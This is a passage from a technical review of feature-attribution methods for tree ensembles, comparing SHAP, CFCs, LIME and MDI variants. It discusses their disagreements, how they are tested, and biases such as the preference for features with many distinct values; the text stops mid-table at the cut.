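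In the five-feature example, the output is 1 only if all five yes/no features are yes, and all combinations are equally common. When all five are yes, each feature's SHAP value is 0.194. The Banzhaf value is calculated with each of the other four features known with probability one half. Each of those features then contributes an average factor of 0.75, so the value is 0.5 × 0.75⁴, or 0.158. Each method ranks all five features equally, but the Banzhaf values add up to 0.79, while the prediction exceeds the average output by 0.97. Banzhaf values are therefore a poor choice when the attributions have to account for the whole prediction.

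Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, compared the rankings from the two methods on four real datasets. They counted the swaps of two features needed to turn one ranking into the other, and averaged the counts over cases. The table gives their results for boosted models and single deep trees.

| Dataset | Columns | Boosted trees: depth limit | Top 3 | Top 10 | Single tree: depth limit | Top 3 | Top 10 |
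|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| NHANES health survey | 79 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 14 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | 647 | 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

For the boosted models, the top three features were almost always the same and in the same order. On three of the four datasets, the top ten matched after about one swap or less. The rankings for the deep trees matched much less closely. Two random orders of the same ten features are about 7.1 swaps apart on average, so the rankings for the health insurance tree were hardly closer than chance.

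Karczmarz and colleagues blame rounding errors in the Shapley calculation. They built an artificial, lopsided tree whose true attributions they knew, and found that rounding errors swamped the Shapley results at a depth of about 50, while the Banzhaf errors stayed negligible. Two implementations of the same Shapley algorithm also gave clearly different explanations for one case in the health insurance tree. This is good reason to distrust Shapley values for very deep trees. But deep trees can also contain interactions among many features, which make the two formulas differ even without rounding errors, and the experiment can't separate these causes on real data.

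Karczmarz and colleagues also prove that some attribution methods must agree on global importance under certain conditions. Suppose all features are yes/no, every combination is equally common, and changing a feature from no to yes never raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. A feature's mean absolute attribution is then the same for any fixed way of weighting the sets, and equals half the average change in the output when the feature's value flips. In the two-feature tree, flipping A changes the output by 1 in half of the cases and by 0 in the rest, so both CFCs and SHAP values gave A a global importance of 0.25, even though every explanation differed.

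### Different versions of Shapley values

Doumard and colleagues compared explanations on 304 small datasets, using four types of model with default settings: logistic regression, a support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest possible margin), a random forest and XGBoost. They measured how far each other method deviated from their reference, the Shapley values computed from every possible set of features:

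- KernelSHAP used ten representative background cases, chosen by clustering.
- TreeSHAP, for the two tree models, ran once with the whole dataset as background and once with the averages stored in the trees.
- A coalition-based method grouped correlated features and calculated Shapley values within those groups only, in roughly a quarter of the reference's time.
- LIME used 100 altered copies of each case.

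With fewer than six features, KernelSHAP was closer to the reference than the coalition-based method, and LIME was the furthest away. With more features, the coalition-based method was closer than KernelSHAP. Both versions of TreeSHAP were closer to the reference than KernelSHAP, but in wider datasets they were further away than the coalition-based method. Deviations were smallest for logistic regression. They were larger for XGBoost than for random forests, except with the coalition-based method.

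Doumard and colleagues interpret these deviations as a lack of precision in SHAP, which is doubtful for TreeSHAP. With the whole dataset as background, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for its own value function, so it must differ from the reference mostly because the value functions differ. They describe SHAP as a way to avoid retraining the model without a feature, which implies that their reference does retrain it. A retrained model can use a correlated feature in place of the missing one, while TreeSHAP keeps the original model and fills in the missing value. The two methods therefore measure different things, and a deviation between them is not evidence of an error in TreeSHAP.

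Doumard and colleagues also measured how strongly each method concentrates importance on a few features. They sorted the features by global importance, added up their shares one by one, and took the area under the resulting curve. The area is 0.5 if all features are equally important, and 0.65 if one of two features has 80% of the importance. They give the maximum as 1, but with p features the area can only reach 1 − 1/(2p), which is 0.75 for two features and 0.96 for 13. This cap doesn't affect comparisons of methods on the same datasets.

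SHAP methods concentrated importance the most for every type of model, while the coalition-based methods and LIME spread it more evenly. SHAP's global rankings are therefore easier to read, but they can hide features that overlap with a stronger one. The 2023 journal version, *A quantitative approach for the comparison of additive local explanation methods*, uses the same number of datasets but six metrics instead of three.

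#### The heart disease example

Doumard and colleagues used each method to explain a random forest trained on the South African heart disease data. Tobacco and age ranked high under nearly every method, although age ranked only fifth under the faster coalition-based method. Alcohol, blood pressure and a personality score were always among the four least important features.

The importance of family history of heart disease varied most across methods. It ranked first for LIME and third for SHAP, and had fairly low importance for the coalition-based methods. Part of the gap between LIME and SHAP may come from what they measure. For a yes/no feature, a LIME weight can reflect the whole difference in prediction between having a family history and not having one. A SHAP value measures the difference from the average patient, which is only about half as large when the feature is common.

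The obesity results show how correlated features can affect explanations. LIME and SHAP treated higher obesity as lowering the predicted risk, which contradicts medical knowledge. Obesity and body fat are closely related in these data, so the forest may have used body fat to capture the harmful effect and obesity to make a small correction. The reference method usually gave a man high influences for both features or low influences for both, as expected if it retrains the model without each feature.

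#### KernelSHAP, sampling SHAP and TreeSHAP

Ayad and colleagues included three versions of SHAP in their tests on random forests: TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP, and sampling SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a random sample of feature orders. On German Credit Risk, with 1,000 loan applicants and 23 features, all three had the same top ten features, but KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP put only seven of them in the same positions. On Cervical Cancer, with 858 patients and 35 features, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP again had the same top ten features.

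Sampling noise probably explains only a small part of such differences when the background data stay fixed. Thackshanaramana reports a variance of 0.007 when KernelSHAP explained the same prediction repeatedly, compared with 0.145 between different models. Changing the background data can matter more, as it did in the reruns by Hwang and colleagues.

### SHAP values and LIME

LIME's slope and a SHAP value can have opposite signs and both be correct. Suppose each extra year of age adds 0.02 to a model's log-odds, and the average age is 45. For a 35-year-old, LIME's slope for age is +0.02, because the output rises with age. The SHAP value is −0.20, because this person is ten years younger than average.

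Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, put LIME slopes in the same units as SHAP values by multiplying each slope by the feature's value minus its training average. For a slope of 0.02, a value of 35 and an average of 45, this gives 0.02 × (35 − 45) = −0.20, which matches the SHAP value in this example. Comparisons that skip this step can count a difference in units as a disagreement about the model.

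LIME usually agrees least with the other methods on tabular data. Ayad and colleagues found this on German Credit Risk, where LIME shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods. On the heart data, it ranked the leading features differently from every other method. On Cervical Cancer, neither LIME nor a second method that fits simple local models ranked features comparably to CFCs. Ayad and colleagues suggest that these two methods also differ from each other because they generate their altered cases differently.

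Some of the gap in Doumard and colleagues' study may be noise. They ran LIME with 100 altered copies of each case, while Thackshanaramana used 5,000. A linear model fitted to 100 copies of a case with 13 features will vary noticeably from run to run, so LIME would probably have done better with more copies.

Ayad and colleagues also report average distances between the methods, but some of these numbers can't be right. On Cervical Cancer, the second local method's average distance to the other five is 0.22, so those five distances add up to 1.1. Two methods can't be farther apart than the sum of their distances to a third, so no method's average distance can exceed 1.1, but the paper reports 1.44 for KernelSHAP. The overlaps between top-ten lists are safer evidence.

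*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, applies TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME to the German Credit data. The three methods showed similar patterns for the loan's length and amount, the applicant's checking account status and some savings categories. For other feature values, they differed in the size or even the direction of an effect. *XALIGN* treats agreement as evidence that a pattern is not an artifact of one technique. Agreement between LIME and TreeSHAP is stronger evidence of this than agreement between KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, which estimate nearly the same quantity.

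### Methods with little in common

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, which measure how a neural network's output responds to tiny changes in its inputs. They used two tabular datasets, COMPAS (4,937 defendants, seven features) and German Credit (1,000 applicants, 20 features), and also news sentences and images.

For a neural network on COMPAS, the rank correlations varied widely. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on several cases, meaning they ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Both methods in the first pair consistently disagreed with both methods in the second.

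This split resembles the one between LIME and SHAP. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two also take the feature's value into account. Even in a linear model, where a feature's gradient is its weight, multiplying the gradient by the feature's value can change its sign and rank.

The results on the other kinds of data were just as varied:

- On news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the 11 most important words.
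- On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features.
- On the same images, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed most on images, where both switch the same segments on and off and fit a linear model to the results. Both can also remove words from a sentence, but on news sentences KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were only about 0.2 to 0.4. These sentences averaged about 44 words, so the methods had to rank many weak features.

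Only a small part of the study by Krishna and colleagues applies to tree ensembles. A tree's output is flat between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods don't work. That leaves one of the 15 pairs of methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. Krishna and colleagues report similar levels of disagreement for random forests and boosted trees, but they tested neither CFCs nor TreeSHAP, so their result doesn't contradict the high correlations that Loecher and Qi found.

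They also asked 25 researchers and industry practitioners to compare pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of their answers, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This share doesn't estimate how often methods disagree in practice, because the study's designers had picked examples with various levels of agreement. When explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option. That preference is evidence of KernelSHAP's reputation, since nothing in the task could show which explanation was correct.

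### Properties of the data that predict disagreement

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, attribute disagreement between explanation methods to differences in how they handle feature interactions and dependent features. They illustrate both with the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₁ and X₂ are independent with mean zero, X₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₄ is X₃ plus random noise.

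#### Interactions

For a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1, the term 3X₁X₂ adds 3 to the output. A method that ignores interactions gives X₁ no credit for it, because the effect of X₁ alone averages zero. A method that counts the whole interaction credits X₁ with 3. SHAP splits the credit equally, giving X₁ and X₂ 1.5 each. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods treat unknown features in the same way, the difference between their attributions for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that include it, so the methods agree exactly if there are no such interactions.

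This result also explains the gap between CFCs and SHAP values. In the two-feature tree that splits on A first, the interaction between A and B has a size of 0.25 in every case. The CFC method assigns all of it to B, the last feature on the path, while SHAP assigns half to each feature, so the two methods differ by 0.125 for each feature.

Herbinger and colleagues tested their theory by dividing a dataset of hourly bike rentals, with ten features on time and weather, into regions where interactions are weak. Rentals peak in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the effect of the hour depends on the kind of day. The table shows how much disagreement remained on test data as the number of regions grew, as a percentage of the disagreement without any division.

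| Source of disagreement | Model | 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions | random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Dependent features | boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Dependent features | random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

The interaction rows compare each case's curve for a feature with the average curve over all cases. The other rows compare two average curves, one that fills in the other features from the whole dataset and one that uses only cases with similar values of the feature. A single split removed most of the disagreement in every row, which is good evidence for the theory on this dataset. The experiment did not include CFCs or LIME. Herbinger and colleagues warn that smoothly changing interactions may need many regions, which makes the explanations harder to read.

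Two other results fit this account. The global rankings in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* agreed least with TreeSHAP's on bike-sharing data, where the correlation was 0.76, compared with a mean of 0.91 over five datasets. In the studies by Doumard et al. and Krishna et al., methods tended to agree better on logistic regression, which has no interactions on the log-odds scale, than on more complex models.

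#### Correlated features

In the *GRANITE* example, X₄ adds 2 to the output when X₄ = 1 and doesn't interact with any other feature. A method that averages over all cases gives it a credit of 2, but one that averages only over cases with a similar X₄ gives it about 2.76, because a high X₄ makes it likely that X₃ is also 1.

Correlation can also separate CFCs from SHAP values without any interaction in the model. Take a tree whose output is half of A plus half of B, and suppose that each feature is yes in half of the cases and that the two match in 80% of them. The attributions for a case where both are yes, if the tree splits on A first, are:

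| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| CFC | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Path-dependent SHAP | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If A and B were independent, all three methods would give 0.25 to each. When they are correlated, the CFC method credits A for most of what A reveals about B, and path-dependent SHAP does so to a lesser extent. Greedy training makes this worse because it keeps choosing the slightly stronger of two nearly identical features for the first split.

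Correlation between features can change which method does best. Selbæk and Hammer tested on 13 real and nine synthetic datasets whether explanations contain enough information to rebuild a model's predictions. When the features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction for each value of a feature. On real data with dependent features, SHAP did better.

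#### Number of features

Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. They suggest that more features allow more possible rankings, which makes a match less likely. Part of the difference is chance, because two random rankings put a given feature in the same position one time in seven with seven features and one time in 20 with 20. Thackshanaramana likewise found that the SHAP rankings of different models agree less on datasets with many features.

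*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies the same problem for a single method applied to refitted models. It trains 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets, with random sampling of cases and features, and ranks the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, meaning that the order of at least one pair of correlated features flipped more than 10% of the time.

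| Features in the dataset | Datasets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 20 | 34 | 35% |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 93% |
| 100 or more | 14 | 93% |

The definition of an unstable dataset exaggerates the large jump at 20 features, because one unstable pair is enough to make a dataset unstable and wide datasets have many more correlated pairs. If each pair independently had a 3% chance of being unstable, a dataset with 10 correlated pairs would have a 26% chance of at least one unstable pair, and a dataset with 100 would have a 95% chance. Individual pairs may be no less stable in wide data than in narrow data. The share of correlated pairs that flip in each dataset would show whether they are.

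## Testing whether an importance score is right

A public dataset records what happened in each case, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, but not how much each feature contributed to that outcome or to a model's prediction of it. Loecher points out that even for a linear regression, no theory defines a true importance that an estimate should match. Researchers therefore test scores indirectly, by retraining models on some of the features, hiding features from a fitted model, simulating data with known causes, or explaining models simple enough to read.

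### Faithful to the model or to the data

An attribution is faithful to the model if it describes how the model's output depends on a feature, and faithful to the data if it describes how informative the feature is about the outcome. The two can differ when a model overfits, because its output may then depend on a feature that has little relation to the outcome.

Suppose the outcome is a coin flip and a tree makes one split, on a meaningless ID number, that divides the training cases into two equal halves. By chance, 70% of the cases in one half have the outcome 1, and 30% in the other. The tree predicts 0.7 for the first half and 0.3 for the second, and its average output is 0.5. CFCs and SHAP values both give the ID an attribution of +0.2 or −0.2 in every case. These attributions describe the tree exactly, but the ID doesn't help predict new cases, which have a 50% chance of either outcome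 on both sides of the split.

A score that uses the outcomes can show the difference. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss (its prediction error) instead of its output. *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021) notes that using the loss makes the score depend on the data as well as the model, unlike SHAP. In the example, with squared error as the loss, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an average loss of 0.25. The tree's loss is 0.21 on the training cases and 0.29 on new ones, so the ID's SAGE value is +0.04 on the training cases and −0.04 on new ones, where the split makes predictions worse. The ID's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.2 on both.

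When features are correlated, a feature's effect on the model's output can also differ from how informative it is about the outcome. If a model uses income and ignores a second column that copies it, the copy has no effect on the output but is just as informative about the outcome. In theory, SAGE gives both columns the same importance. In practice, its algorithm fills in missing features independently of the known ones. According to Covert and colleagues, this makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less.

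An auditor of a bank's model needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, while a biologist looking for disease genes needs one that is faithful to the data. A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other, so the choice of test matters as much as the method's score on it.

### Retraining on feature subsets

Loecher and Qi tested global importance scores with a procedure from Covert and colleagues. The idea is that the scores of a group of features should add up to an estimate of how well a model can predict from that group alone. For each dataset, the procedure repeats four steps several thousand times:

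1. Draw a subset size between zero and the number of features, with every size equally likely.
2. Draw that many features at random.
3. Retrain the model on those features and measure its loss on a test set.
4. Add up the importance scores of those features.

The result is the correlation between the loss and the summed importance, which should be close to −1 for a good score. Loecher and Qi used log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, and 1 minus the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The correlations for SHAP and CFCs were almost identical on every dataset, for both random forests and boosted trees. Loecher and Qi concluded that global CFC scores measure predictive information as faithfully as global SHAP scores do.

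#### Can the test separate methods?

The test has a serious weakness, because subset size alone produces a strong negative correlation between total importance and loss. A subset of nine features out of ten usually has a lower loss than a subset of one, and it has a higher total importance under almost any set of positive scores.

A simple case shows how strong. Suppose each feature lowers the loss by a fixed amount, so that the true importances are known. Let both the true amounts and the scores vary across the d features with a standard deviation equal to their mean, and let r be the correlation between the two. With many subsets drawn as above, the test result is:

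correlation between loss and summed importance = −(d + 2 + 2r) / (d + 4)

| Features | Unrelated scores (r = 0) | Mediocre scores (r = 0.5) | Perfect scores (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.78 | −0.89 | −1 |
| 10 | −0.86 | −0.93 | −1 |
| 20 | −0.92 | −0.96 | −1 |
| 50 | −0.96 | −0.98 | −1 |

With 50 features, importance scores unrelated to the truth reach −0.96. The test separates methods better when a few features hold most of the importance, but it always gives a method credit for the size of the subset.

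The same arithmetic explains why SHAP and CFCs came out almost identical. If their global scores have a correlation of 0.95 across 10 features, their totals over random subsets have a correlation of 0.993. Two methods with such similar scores must get nearly the same result, whether the scores are right or wrong. The test therefore confirms that the two global rankings are similar but adds little evidence that either is correct.

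A control with random scores would fix much of this. The researcher shuffles the SHAP importances among the features, adds up the shuffled scores for the same subsets, and repeats this 1,000 times. The control needs no further retraining, which is the step that takes the most compute. If the real scores give a correlation of −0.95 and the shuffled ones average −0.86, the 0.09 difference is the evidence for the method. The researcher could also calculate the correlation separately for each subset size, because the correlation for unrelated scores then averages zero. This works poorly for datasets with few features, since four features have only six subsets of size two.

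#### Positive correlations

On a few datasets, models whose features had a higher summed importance predicted worse, as measured by log loss. Loecher and Qi suspect that the scores overfit the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that these datasets have almost no signal. On such a dataset, a model with no features predicts the class shares and has a moderate log loss, while a model with many features fits noise and makes confident mistakes, which raise its log loss. Shuffled scores would then also correlate positively with log loss, so the shuffled control would show which explanation holds.

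Retraining also tests faithfulness to the data. Covert and colleagues distinguish between the predictive power a particular model gets from a set of features and the most any model could get from them. A retrained model estimates the second. If two columns are identical, the retrained model predicts just as well without one of them, although the original model may have used both. A score that describes the original model perfectly can therefore fail a retraining test.

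### Keeping only the top-ranked features

Retraining can also test local explanations. Liang and colleagues used it to compare their method, Local MDI+, with LIME, TreeSHAP and Local MDI on 12 datasets.

Local MDI+ uses the fact that a decision tree makes the same predictions as a linear regression with one column for each split. The method builds those columns, adds the raw feature, and fits a new regression with a penalty on large coefficients, using both in-bag and out-of-bag cases. To score a feature for one case, it multiplies the value in each of the feature's columns by that column's coefficient, adds the products, and averages the totals over the trees.

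Liang and colleagues ranked the features separately for each training case, kept the top 10%, 20% and so on, and replaced the rest with their averages. They retrained a random forest on the masked data and measured its performance on the unmasked test set. Local MDI+ had the best average rank at every percentage. With 10% of the features kept, the average ranks over the 12 datasets were 1.25 for Local MDI+, 2.17 for LIME, 2.83 for TreeSHAP and 3.75 for Local MDI.

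The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 10% in predictive performance, but the gain varies widely between datasets. The table shows results on six full datasets with 10% of the features kept. The measure is AUROC for classification (the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one) and R-squared for regression, which is negative when a model does worse than predicting the average.

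| Dataset | Measure | Local MDI+ | TreeSHAP | Local MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pol | AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| House 16H | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Miami Housing | R-squared | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| Super Conductivity | R-squared | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| SARCOS | R-squared | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Wave Energy | R-squared | 0.72 | −0.19 | −0.96 |

The consistent lead is good evidence that Local MDI+ finds predictive features, but the test partly measures something other than how predictive the features are. Keeping more features should improve the score, yet on Super Conductivity the R-squared for Local MDI+ fell from 0.83 with 10% of the features to 0.76 with 30%. On House 16H, the AUROC for TreeSHAP fell from 0.81 with 20% to 0.77 with 30%.

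The likely cause is a mismatch between training and test data. In the masked training table, an average value often marks a feature that did not matter for that case. The pattern of these values can reveal the outcome, because the forest that ranked the features was trained on those outcomes. The test cases have no such pattern. The comparison also lacks a random ranking and a single global ranking for all cases, which would show how much of the performance comes from choosing features case by case.

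The test also favours Local MDI+ because its scores describe a new regression fitted to the outcomes, not the forest's own predictions. Local MDI+ can therefore find predictive features better than TreeSHAP does while describing the forest less accurately.

Liang and colleagues also measured stability. They fitted five forests with different seeds, listed each case's top features in each, and counted the distinct features. Local MDI+ selected the fewest. With at least five cases per leaf and the top 10% of features, the average stability ranks were 1.17 for Local MDI+, 2.42 for TreeSHAP, 2.92 for LIME and 3.58 for Local MDI. When they removed components of the method, they found that the raw feature accounted for most of the gain in stability, while the out-of-bag cases gave the largest gain in predictive features. Stability is useful to anyone who must defend an explanation, but it is not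 evidence of correctness, since a method that always listed the features in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable.

### Hiding features from the fitted model

An older approach avoids retraining by hiding features from the model and checking how its output changes. Lundberg and colleagues used it in 2019 to support TreeSHAP, applying 21 metrics to eight explanation methods, three types of model and three datasets.

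Three of the metrics measured running time, how closely the attributions add up to the output, and whether theory guarantees consistency. The other 18 covered every combination of three choices:

- whether to keep or remove the top features
- whether to rank them by positive, negative or absolute attribution
- whether to replace hidden values with the average, with values from random training cases, or with values estimated from the correlated features

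One metric was the model's output after hiding all but the features that raised a prediction most, measured for 11 fractions of the features. Better methods keep this output higher. TreeSHAP performed best overall, and CFCs improved as the number of trees grew, which fits their convergence to SHAP values.

These metrics test faithfulness to the model because the model never changes, which suits SHAP values, but they aren't neutral. Shapley methods satisfy the sum and consistency metrics by design, and interventional SHAP defines a missing feature the same way some of the metrics hide one, by replacing its value with random training values. Replacing hidden values with averages instead can create impossible patients, such as one with anaemia and a normal red cell count, while estimating them from correlated features rewards methods that give credit to those features. Lundberg and colleagues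 considered metrics that retrain the model but left them out because they can mislead.

### Simulated data with known causes

In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that produces the outcome and so knows which features are relevant, but deciding how much importance each one should get is harder.

Ayad and colleagues generated 24 datasets of 1,000 cases with two features. In half of them the class followed XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two features is true. In the other half it followed NOT, which simply reverses the first feature. They varied the correlation between the features (0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1) and the share of flipped labels (0, 25% or 50%), then compared six explanation methods with these "true" importances:

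| Rule | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, no noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| NOT, no noise | 1 | the correlation |
| With noise | value above × share of flipped labels | value above × share of flipped labels |

This definition has several errors. Its noise factor raises the importance of each XOR feature from 0.125 to 0.25 as the share of flipped labels rises from 25% to 50%, but importance should fall to 0 at 50%, where the labels are random. Flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies every effect by 1 − 2ε, so the correct factors are 0.5 at 25% and 0 at 50%.

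The NOT rule mixes the two kinds of faithfulness. The rule never uses the second feature, so that feature's importance to the true model is zero. If the second feature is correlated with the first, it carries information about the outcome, but the two should then share the importance. With a correlation of 0.9, the "true" values add up to 1.9, but Ayad and colleagues rescaled every method's estimates to add up to 1, so no method could match them. The XOR definition fails when the correlation is 1, because it treats both features as necessary even though each determines the other and either one is enough to predict the class.

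Some of their findings do not depend on these values. LIME and a second local method gave too much importance to the irrelevant feature in the NOT data, which is clearly wrong when the features are independent. Their advice to avoid CFCs on noisy data has weaker support, because CFCs were about as stable as TreeSHAP when averaged over all noise levels. The scores were 0.24 and 0.25 on XOR and 0.19 for both on NOT (lower is more stable).

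A safer design tests only whether a method ranks the relevant features above the irrelevant ones. Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes from a few randomly chosen columns of real feature tables. Local MDI+ was generally the best at separating those columns from the rest. On the regression datasets, when the outcome rule multiplied features together, Local MDI+ had a clear advantage only with weak signals. All the outcome rules also included a linear part, which suits Local MDI+ because it adds the raw feature to its regression.

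They also simulated 250 cases with 100 features. Fifty of the features were correlated with one another, and six of those affected the outcome. At very high correlations, LIME, TreeSHAP and Local MDI ranked independent noise features above those six, and only Local MDI+ ranked the six highest. The trees spread their splits over the correlated group, so each member received little credit. Such low scores are a fault if the goal is to find the causes, but they may accurately describe a forest that relies a little on each correlated feature.

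### Models simple enough to read

Another study avoided simulated data by explaining models whose feature contributions can be calculated directly. It fitted linear regression, logistic regression and naive Bayes (which treats features as independent within each class) to 40 tabular datasets. In a linear regression, a feature contributes its weight multiplied by its value. The other two models also add up one contribution per feature, but on the log-odds scale. The study calculated the rank correlation between these contributions and the explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and a method that shuffles one feature at a time.

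LIME and KernelSHAP passed the study's accuracy threshold on all the linear regression datasets but often failed it on the classifiers. On one audit dataset, the best average correlation was 0.075 for logistic regression and 0.061 for naive Bayes. The study concluded that people should not trust these explanations for high-stakes classification.

That conclusion is too strong for SHAP, because the study defines a feature's "true" contribution differently from SHAP. Suppose 90% of loan applicants have a job, and having one adds 1 to the log-odds. For an applicant with a job, the study's contribution is weight times value, which is 1, but the SHAP value is 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average. If debt contributes 0.5 under both definitions, the job ranks first under the study's definition, but debt ranks first in a perfectly accurate SHAP explanation. The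 two definitions agree for numerical features, which the study rescaled to have an average of zero, but not for one-hot columns. This may partly explain why accuracy tended to fall as datasets had more categories.

The study also checked how well tests that hide features and measure the change in the model's output identify the accurate methods. For logistic regression, the method that shuffles features did best on these tests, although LIME was closest to the true contributions on average. Doing well on these tests is therefore an unreliable sign of accuracy.

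One way to test importance scores for tree ensembles is to use a boosted model whose trees have only one split each. Such a model has no interactions between features, so each feature's contribution can be read directly from the model. But CFCs and SHAP values are identical there, so this test can't show which is better. When features interact, the two methods differ, and a known answer is harder to find because the right way to divide an interaction is a matter of definition.

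### The bias that MDI, CFCs and SHAP values share

The passenger ID in the Titanic forest was chosen for splits by chance because it had so many distinct values. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) shows the same effect in simulations, where noisy features with more varied values receive more splits. Deep trees make the problem worse, because a node with only a few cases is easy to divide by chance. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) proves an upper limit on MDI's expected bias that is inversely proportional to the minimum leaf size. In its simulations, SHAP's bias also grew with tree depth.

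Loecher tested how badly this misleads a search for relevant features. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 cases and 50 features. The first feature had two distinct values, the second had three, and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten features affected the outcome. The test is deliberately hard because the features with the most values are all noise. The table shows the average AUROC for separating relevant features from noise, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

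| Importance score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MDI | 0.10 |
| SHAP, in-bag cases only | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, all cases | 0.66 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag cases only | 0.73 |
| Corrected impurity, in-bag and out-of-bag cases | 0.92 |

MDI ranked a noise feature above a relevant one about 90% of the time. SHAP did better, probably because positive and negative attributions from different trees can cancel, while the impurity reductions that MDI adds up are never negative.

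#### The out-of-bag correction

The coin-flip tree shows how Loecher's correction works. Ordinary Gini impurity is the chance that two random draws from a node's training cases belong to different classes. The corrected version draws one case from the in-bag cases and one from the out-of-bag cases:

corrected impurity = p_in × (1 − p_oob) + p_oob × (1 − p_in)

Here p_in and p_oob are the shares of class 1 among the node's in-bag and out-of-bag cases. Before the split on the ID, both shares and both impurities are 0.5. After the split, the in-bag shares are 0.7 and 0.3, so the ordinary impurity falls to 0.42 on each side and the ID gets credit for a reduction of 0.08. The out-of-bag shares are still about 0.5, because the ID has no real effect. The corrected impurity is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the reduction is zero.

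Calculating CFCs and SHAP values on out-of-bag cases is not enough to correct them, because the ID still moves every output by 0.2 in one direction or the other. Loecher multiplied each attribution by the outcome (0 or 1) before averaging. On the in-bag cases, the average is (0.2 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3) / 2 = 0.04, the tree's reduction in squared error. On the out-of-bag cases, it is (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 2 = 0. In general, averaging CFCs this way over the in-bag cases gives MDI exactly. In the Titanic forest, this weighting removed the passenger ID's importance from the out-of-bag SHAP scores.

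The correction produces only a global score, so the local explanation of passenger 42 still credits the ID, as it should if the aim is to describe the forest. Boosted trees have no out-of-bag cases by default, so Sun, in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, multiplies each tree's attributions by the labels of a separate validation set. Sun also questions whether a useless feature's score should average exactly zero, since negative scores for noise can make relevant features easier to find. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reduces the bias without extra data by using a smaller, pessimistic version of each SHAP value, with no claim that this removes the bias completely.

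#### Why agreement cannot reveal the bias

CFCs and SHAP values share this bias, so comparing them cannot reveal it. In the coin-flip tree, both give the ID the same attribution in every case, so the correlation for that feature is 1. A benchmark like Loecher and Qi's would count this meaningless column as a perfect success. Adding datasets would make the estimate of average agreement more precise but would not correct the error.

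Researchers can measure the bias by adding a shuffled copy of each column before training. The copy has the same number of distinct values as the original but no relation to the outcome. If CFCs and SHAP values both rank the copies high, their agreement reflects a common error on that dataset. If a real feature scores no higher than its copy, neither method gives evidence that it matters. The extra columns change the trees, so researchers would need to remove the copies and refit the model before comparing ordinary explanations.

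### The impossibility theorem

Even an attribution that describes the model perfectly may not answer the question a user has in mind. A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) concerns questions about what the model would do if a feature changed slightly, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. The theorem has three conditions:

- The attributions add up to the output minus a reference value.
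- The attributions for the sum of two models are the sum of their attributions.
- The class of models is rich enough to change its behaviour near one case without changing much elsewhere.

Under these conditions, the attributions can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions. SHAP values meet the first two conditions.

For example, suppose two models predict a risk from age alone, and the data contain equal numbers of people aged 30, 40, 50 and 60.

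| Age | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
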